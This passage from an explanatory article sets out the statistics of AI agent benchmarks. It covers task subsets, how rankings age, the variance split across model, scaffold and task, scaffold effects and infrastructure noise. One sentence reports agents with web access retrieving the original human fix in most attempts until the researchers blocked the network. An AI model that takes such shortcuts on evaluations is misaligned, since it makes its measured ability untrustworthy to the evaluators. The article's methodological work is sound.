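Suppose the 50 tasks that agents A and B attempted consist of 15 easy, 20 mid-range and 15 hard ones. Both agents solve all the easy tasks. A also solves 11 of the mid-range tasks and 4 of the hard ones, while B solves 15 of the mid-range tasks and 5 of the hard ones. If an evaluator keeps only the mid-range tasks, A's score falls from 60% to 55% and B's rises from 70% to 75%. B is still ahead, but the gap has doubled to 20 percentage points.

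The larger gap isn't stronger evidence. If B alone solves seven of the mid-range tasks and A alone solves three, the exact p-value is 0.34, compared with 0.27 for the 9-to-4 split on all 50 tasks. B's 75% also isn't directly comparable to another agent's score on all 50 tasks, because the two scores cover different sets of tasks.

A formula fitted to earlier agents' results can estimate the full score from the subset, but it may predict new agents' scores poorly. Ndzomga measured the accuracy of these predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, $R^2$ fell from 0.90 when leaving out single agents to 0.65 when leaving out whole scaffolds. Over the same two tests, rho fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. On Online Mind2Web with a new scaffold, $R^2$ was negative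 while rho stayed above 0.90.

Random subsets avoid this distortion on average, but any particular one may be too easy or too hard. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separate a subset's error into a shift shared by all models and a part specific to each. The shared shift changes every score but not their order, which is one reason subsets preserve rankings better than scores. Testing more models doesn't average this shift out, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. If agents' results are as strongly correlated as A's and B's, choosing 50 of 500 tasks at random will typically shift all their scores by about 4 points.

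On ten agent benchmarks, Ling and colleagues found that scores on a random fifth of the tasks differed from full-benchmark scores by 3.7 points on average. They reduced this to 3.1 with their own method, which draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one where five test models score closest to their average on a larger pool of tasks. At that subset size, the pool contains four fifths of the benchmark, so running the five models on it takes about as much computation as four full runs. The method is therefore worthwhile only if those results already exist or many more agents will be tested on the subset.

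### Why a chosen subset ages

The mid-range rule selects tasks by how often earlier agents solved them. Suppose a new generation of agents has nine times the odds of solving each task. Tasks that half of the old agents solved now have a pass rate of 90%, and the 30–70% band has moved to 79–95%. Tasks whose pass rate was 10% are now at 50%, so they would separate the new agents best, but the subset doesn't include them.

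Ndzomga saw the selection get worse over time on Terminal-Bench and warns that a sudden jump in ability can make it obsolete faster than gradual progress does. The ranking of later agents in that study still had a rho of 0.975, but those agents arrived within three and a half months and the selection was updated as they came in, so the result doesn't show whether a subset left fixed for a year would keep the ranking.

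Studies of language models differ on how quickly this happens. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which uses item response theory to choose questions, found that its errors hardly changed over three months of newer models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) selects whole benchmarks instead of questions, and in one of its collections, newer models were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones with every method tested. When Ling and colleagues chose questions using older models and tested them on newer ones, every method fitted to past results did worse than random selection. The three best-known methods were off by 2.2 to 8.2 points on average, compared with 2.0 for a random subset. A random subset can't go out of date in this way because it isn't chosen using old results, but its tasks can still become too easy.

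Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark from time to time and choosing new tasks if rho falls below 0.75. This threshold is lenient, since at a rho of 0.75 about one pair of agents in five is typically reversed. A full run is also worthwhile whenever a new agent solves nearly all of the subset, because only the omitted tasks can then show how much better it is.

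## Which errors remain however many tasks are added?

A benchmark with thousands of tasks could establish which of two agents solves more tasks of that kind, but not which agent has the better language model, because a score also depends on the scaffold and on the computer that runs it.

Suppose agents A and B run different models in the same scaffold, and B leads by 10 points after 5,000 tasks. An engineer then moves both models to a second scaffold, where A's model leads by 6 points. Both results can be correct, because one scaffold may suit B's model and the other A's. Running more tasks would only make the estimate of each gap more precise.

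Adding tasks averages out random errors that differ from task to task, but not errors that all the tasks share, such as the effect of running them all in one scaffold. If the gap between two models varies across scaffolds with a standard deviation of 8 points, a comparison in one scaffold estimates the average gap across scaffolds with a standard error of at least about 8 points, however many tasks it includes. Using four scaffolds halves that minimum to about 4 points.

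### Splitting the variance

Hardy and colleagues estimated the size of these errors with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972. They describe each attempt by its log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 2.2 when it succeeds 90% of the time. For a single benchmark, the log-odds are a sum:

$$\text{average} + \text{task} + \text{model} + \text{scaffold} + (\text{task}\times\text{model}) + (\text{task}\times\text{scaffold}) + (\text{model}\times\text{scaffold})$$

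The first few terms describe how easy the task is and how good the model and scaffold are in general. The products are interactions, such as the model × scaffold term, which is positive when a model does better in a scaffold than the quality of each would predict. A statistical fit to all the passes and failures estimates how much each term varies. Luck in a single attempt adds a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29, on this scale.

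The claim determines which terms count as signal. To rank models across scaffolds in general, only the model term does. If every model attempts the same $n$ tasks in the same $s$ scaffolds, the general effects of tasks and scaffolds cancel, and the reliability of the ranking is

$$R_{\text{model}}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{TM}^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{s}+\dfrac{3.29}{ns}}$$

where $M$, $T$ and $S$ stand for model, task and scaffold. This is the squared correlation between the models' measured results and their average performance over all such tasks and scaffolds. As $n$ grows without limit, two of the error terms disappear and the third remains:

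$$R_{\text{model}}\;\to\;\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MS}^2/s}$$

For someone choosing a complete system, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, a good fit between the two is part of what they are buying. All three terms then count as signal:

$$R_{\text{system}}=\frac{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{MS}^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{MS}^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{TM}^2+\sigma_{TS}^2+3.29}{n}}$$

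This formula has no ceiling below 1, because every error term shrinks with more tasks.

In an invented example, the variances are 0.6 for models, 0.3 for scaffolds, 0.3 for model × scaffold, 0.8 for task × model and 1.1 for task × scaffold. With 50 tasks, the reliability for complete systems is 0.92. The table shows the reliability for models.

| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability for models |
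|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one scaffold | 50 | 0.61 |
| 500 tasks, one scaffold | 500 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited tasks, one scaffold | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 tasks, two scaffolds | 50 | 0.71 |
| 50 tasks, four scaffolds | 200 | 0.85 |

Splitting the same 50 attempts between two scaffolds does more for the model ranking than adding any number of tasks in one.

### Systems and models on the HAL benchmarks

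The study covers 22 benchmarks, but its estimates for individual benchmarks come only from the nine in HAL, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Complete systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
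| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks complete systems reliably, but most rank the underlying models poorly. A reliability of 0.148 means that a model's measured result has a correlation of only 0.38 with its performance over scaffolds in general. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, on tau-bench Airline. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, the gain would be 0.005.

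Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. This inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, almost the same as the model reliabilities of 0.148 and 0.841. Under the formulas, the two measures are this close only when $s=1$, so the model reliabilities seem to be for rankings made with a single scaffold. If so, adding a second scaffold would raise GAIA's model reliability from 0.32 to about 0.48, while adding unlimited tasks would leave it at 0.325.

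### The same tasks spread over nine benchmarks

For evaluators who want to know which model is best across many kinds of agent task, a model's particular strength at one kind, such as web errands, is another source of error. Adding more web errands doesn't remove it. To measure this error, Hardy and colleagues fitted all nine benchmarks together. Squaring their estimated standard deviations gives a variance of 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model × benchmark, 0.13 for model × scaffold and 0.30 for model × benchmark × scaffold.

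With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability is

$$\frac{0.61}{0.61+0.27+0.13+0.30}=0.47$$

Nine benchmarks divide the first and third error terms by nine:

$$\frac{0.61}{0.61+0.03+0.13+0.03}=0.76$$

The study's own projections rise from 0.44 to 0.75 with the same total number of tasks. These projections use a limited number of tasks and allow for uncertainty in the variances. The study also estimates that 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for all the tasks. Subsampling the same data also lost little ranking information. A separate fit to 13 benchmarks from the Harbor Index, with three to eight tasks each, gave the same general pattern.

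Spreading tasks out this way helps only if the claim is about many kinds of agent tasks. An airline choosing a customer-service agent would do better with more airline tasks.

The pooled analysis also produces a ranking of the models, adjusted for the benchmarks and scaffolds each one ran with. Hardy and colleagues compared this ranking with four outside benchmarks, leaving out any HAL benchmark that shared tasks with the outside ones. Its Kendall's tau with the outside results averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. Each comparison covers only 6 to 20 models, and the improvement on any single benchmark could be due to chance.

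### What counts as a typical scaffold

HAL has two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Two scaffolds give very little information about how much scaffolds vary. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. These two intervals don't overlap, but the reliability estimates for most of the other benchmarks are too imprecise to distinguish them.

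*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a similar analysis of safety tests, had the same difficulty. It estimated a reliability of 0.251 from five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anything from useless to very good.

The formulas also treat the scaffolds as random draws from a wider population, which the analyst has to define. HAL usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, and these can differ far more than two polished commercial products. Some of the difference may come from grading errors that more tasks wouldn't remove either, since HAL's airline grader failed many of the general-purpose scaffold's runs without checking them.

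Log-odds can also make a benchmark look more useful than it is. Every model tested on SciCode solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. A rise from 2% to 6% is large in log-odds but only four percentage points, so SciCode's reliability of 0.811 doesn't mean its published scores are far apart.

### Reliable rankings with tied leaders

The reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems are consistent with the statistical ties at the top of most leaderboards. A high reliability, like a high rank correlation, mostly reflects differences between agents that are far apart.

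Suppose the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The reliability is $225/(225+9)=0.96$. If an evaluator keeps only the ten best agents, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability falls to $1/(1+9)=0.10$, although the tasks and the standard error haven't changed.

The figure of 0.993 for SWE-bench Verified Mini shows how widely real systems can differ in ability. With 50 tasks, luck in single attempts alone adds an error variance of $3.29/50=0.066$. To reach 0.993, the systems must have a standard deviation of about 3 in log-odds, the difference between a 50% and a 95% chance of solving the same task. Hardy and colleagues note that for many neighbouring models, the probability that one is really better than the other is close to one half.

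### One model in several scaffolds

The reanalysis of 26 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also compared scores for the same model in different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four scaffolds, Claude Haiku 4.5's spanned 22 points across two, and Gemini 3 Pro's spanned only 4 points across four. If a model's results varied between scaffolds only as much as A's and B's would by chance over five runs, its scores in four equally good scaffolds would typically span 4 or 5 points on 89 tasks. Chance could therefore explain Gemini's 4-point range but is unlikely to explain Opus's 15-point range.

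The reanalysis concluded that the choice of scaffold matters more than the choice between neighbouring agents. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because it compares the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds with the gap between two agents that are neighbours because their scores are similar. The entries were also voluntary submissions, so settings other than the scaffold may have differed.

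*EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks, deliberately varied the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 tasks in Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code. The exact McNemar p-value for the difference between Codex and Qwen Code is at most 0.017, which is its value if no task was solved in both, before any correction for the six pairs of scaffolds. Luna's 32.5% in Codex equals GPT-6 Sol's score in Qwen Code, so a table without scaffold names would show the two models as tied or far apart depending on which scaffolds were used.

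Other controlled tests found much smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. The gaps ranged from 0 to 8 points, and only the largest was distinguishable from zero. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds, or harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent), and reran the same combinations to measure noise. No scaffold led consistently, and changing the scaffold usually altered about as many results as a rerun. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another, and this kind of interaction between model and scaffold limits a model ranking.

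*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a likely cause of part of one gap. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached its output limit mid-step. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, while OpenCode's runs often ended before the model wrote any code. A model that writes shorter answers would rarely reach the limit, so this weakness of OpenCode would hardly affect it.

An average difference near zero can also result from opposite effects on different tasks. In *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's own scaffold than in a neutral one on 80 tasks. It scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks from software repositories and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. But Hardy and colleagues also found an 84% posterior probability that success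 on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model.

Very small studies can't distinguish such interactions from luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found that the models' ranking changed with the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth. Both gaps are smaller than the six tasks needed for significance with one run per task.

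### The computer as part of the test

Agents install software and run programs during a task, so their success can depend on how much memory and processing power they get. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by running the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit.

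| Resource limit | Runs with infrastructure errors |
|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

The pass rate was 6 points higher with no memory limit than with the strictest one (p < 0.01). Tripling the strictest limit mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway, so the pass rate changed by no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40). Removing the limit entirely then added almost 4 of the 6 points, because the extra memory let agents succeed with approaches that had been impossible before.

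One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models first install large data-science packages, which can make them run out of memory if the limit is strict. A model that writes the mathematics itself would avoid this problem. Resource limits can therefore change two models' ranking as well as their scores, even if both run on the same computer.

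The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 points over 227 problems with 10 runs each. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing both memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised pass rates by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that had repeatedly timed out.

*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Three points is a reasonable allowance for differences in computing setup, because the 6-point effect is for extreme settings and moderate ones differed by just under 2 points. That allowance doesn't cover the choice of tasks. With 89 tasks and five runs of each, a gap between agents like A and B has to be about 6 points to be statistically significant,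 even on identical computers. The tests covered only Anthropic's models, so the effect of computing setup on other models may be larger or smaller.

### Matching the report to the claim

A report should first state what it ranks. *Terminal-Bench* ranks combinations of a model and a scaffold. If a customer will use one of those exact combinations, they can treat the scaffold's contribution as part of the product, and more tasks will make the comparison more precise. Customers who plan to put the model in a different scaffold have much less reason to rely on the ranking.

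The evaluator should also use the same setup for every agent and publish it, including the scaffold's version and settings, the resource and time limits, and whether agents had internet access. Dickson mentions a study in which the same model and scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents with web access retrieved the original human fix in 312 of 439 attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network.

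Anthropic advises evaluators to publish both the memory each task is guaranteed and the higher amount at which the system stops it, and to set the two close enough that scores at either level differ only by noise. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0, and gave every task an eight-hour time limit that frontier models rarely reach. Its version numbers now also show what a change requires. If the first number increases, agents have to run again. If the second increases, saved runs need new grades, and if the third increases, old results remain valid.

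Finally, the evaluator has to vary whatever the claim covers. Claiming that B's model is better across coding scaffolds in general requires testing several scaffolds and counting the gap in each as one observation. The two gaps of +10 and −6 points average 2 points in favour of B's model, with a standard error of 8. With only two observations, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors to either side, or about 102 points, so it includes practically every possible gap. Four scaffolds would reduce that multiplier to 3.2. An evaluator who can test only two should report both gaps and limit the claim to those scaffolds.
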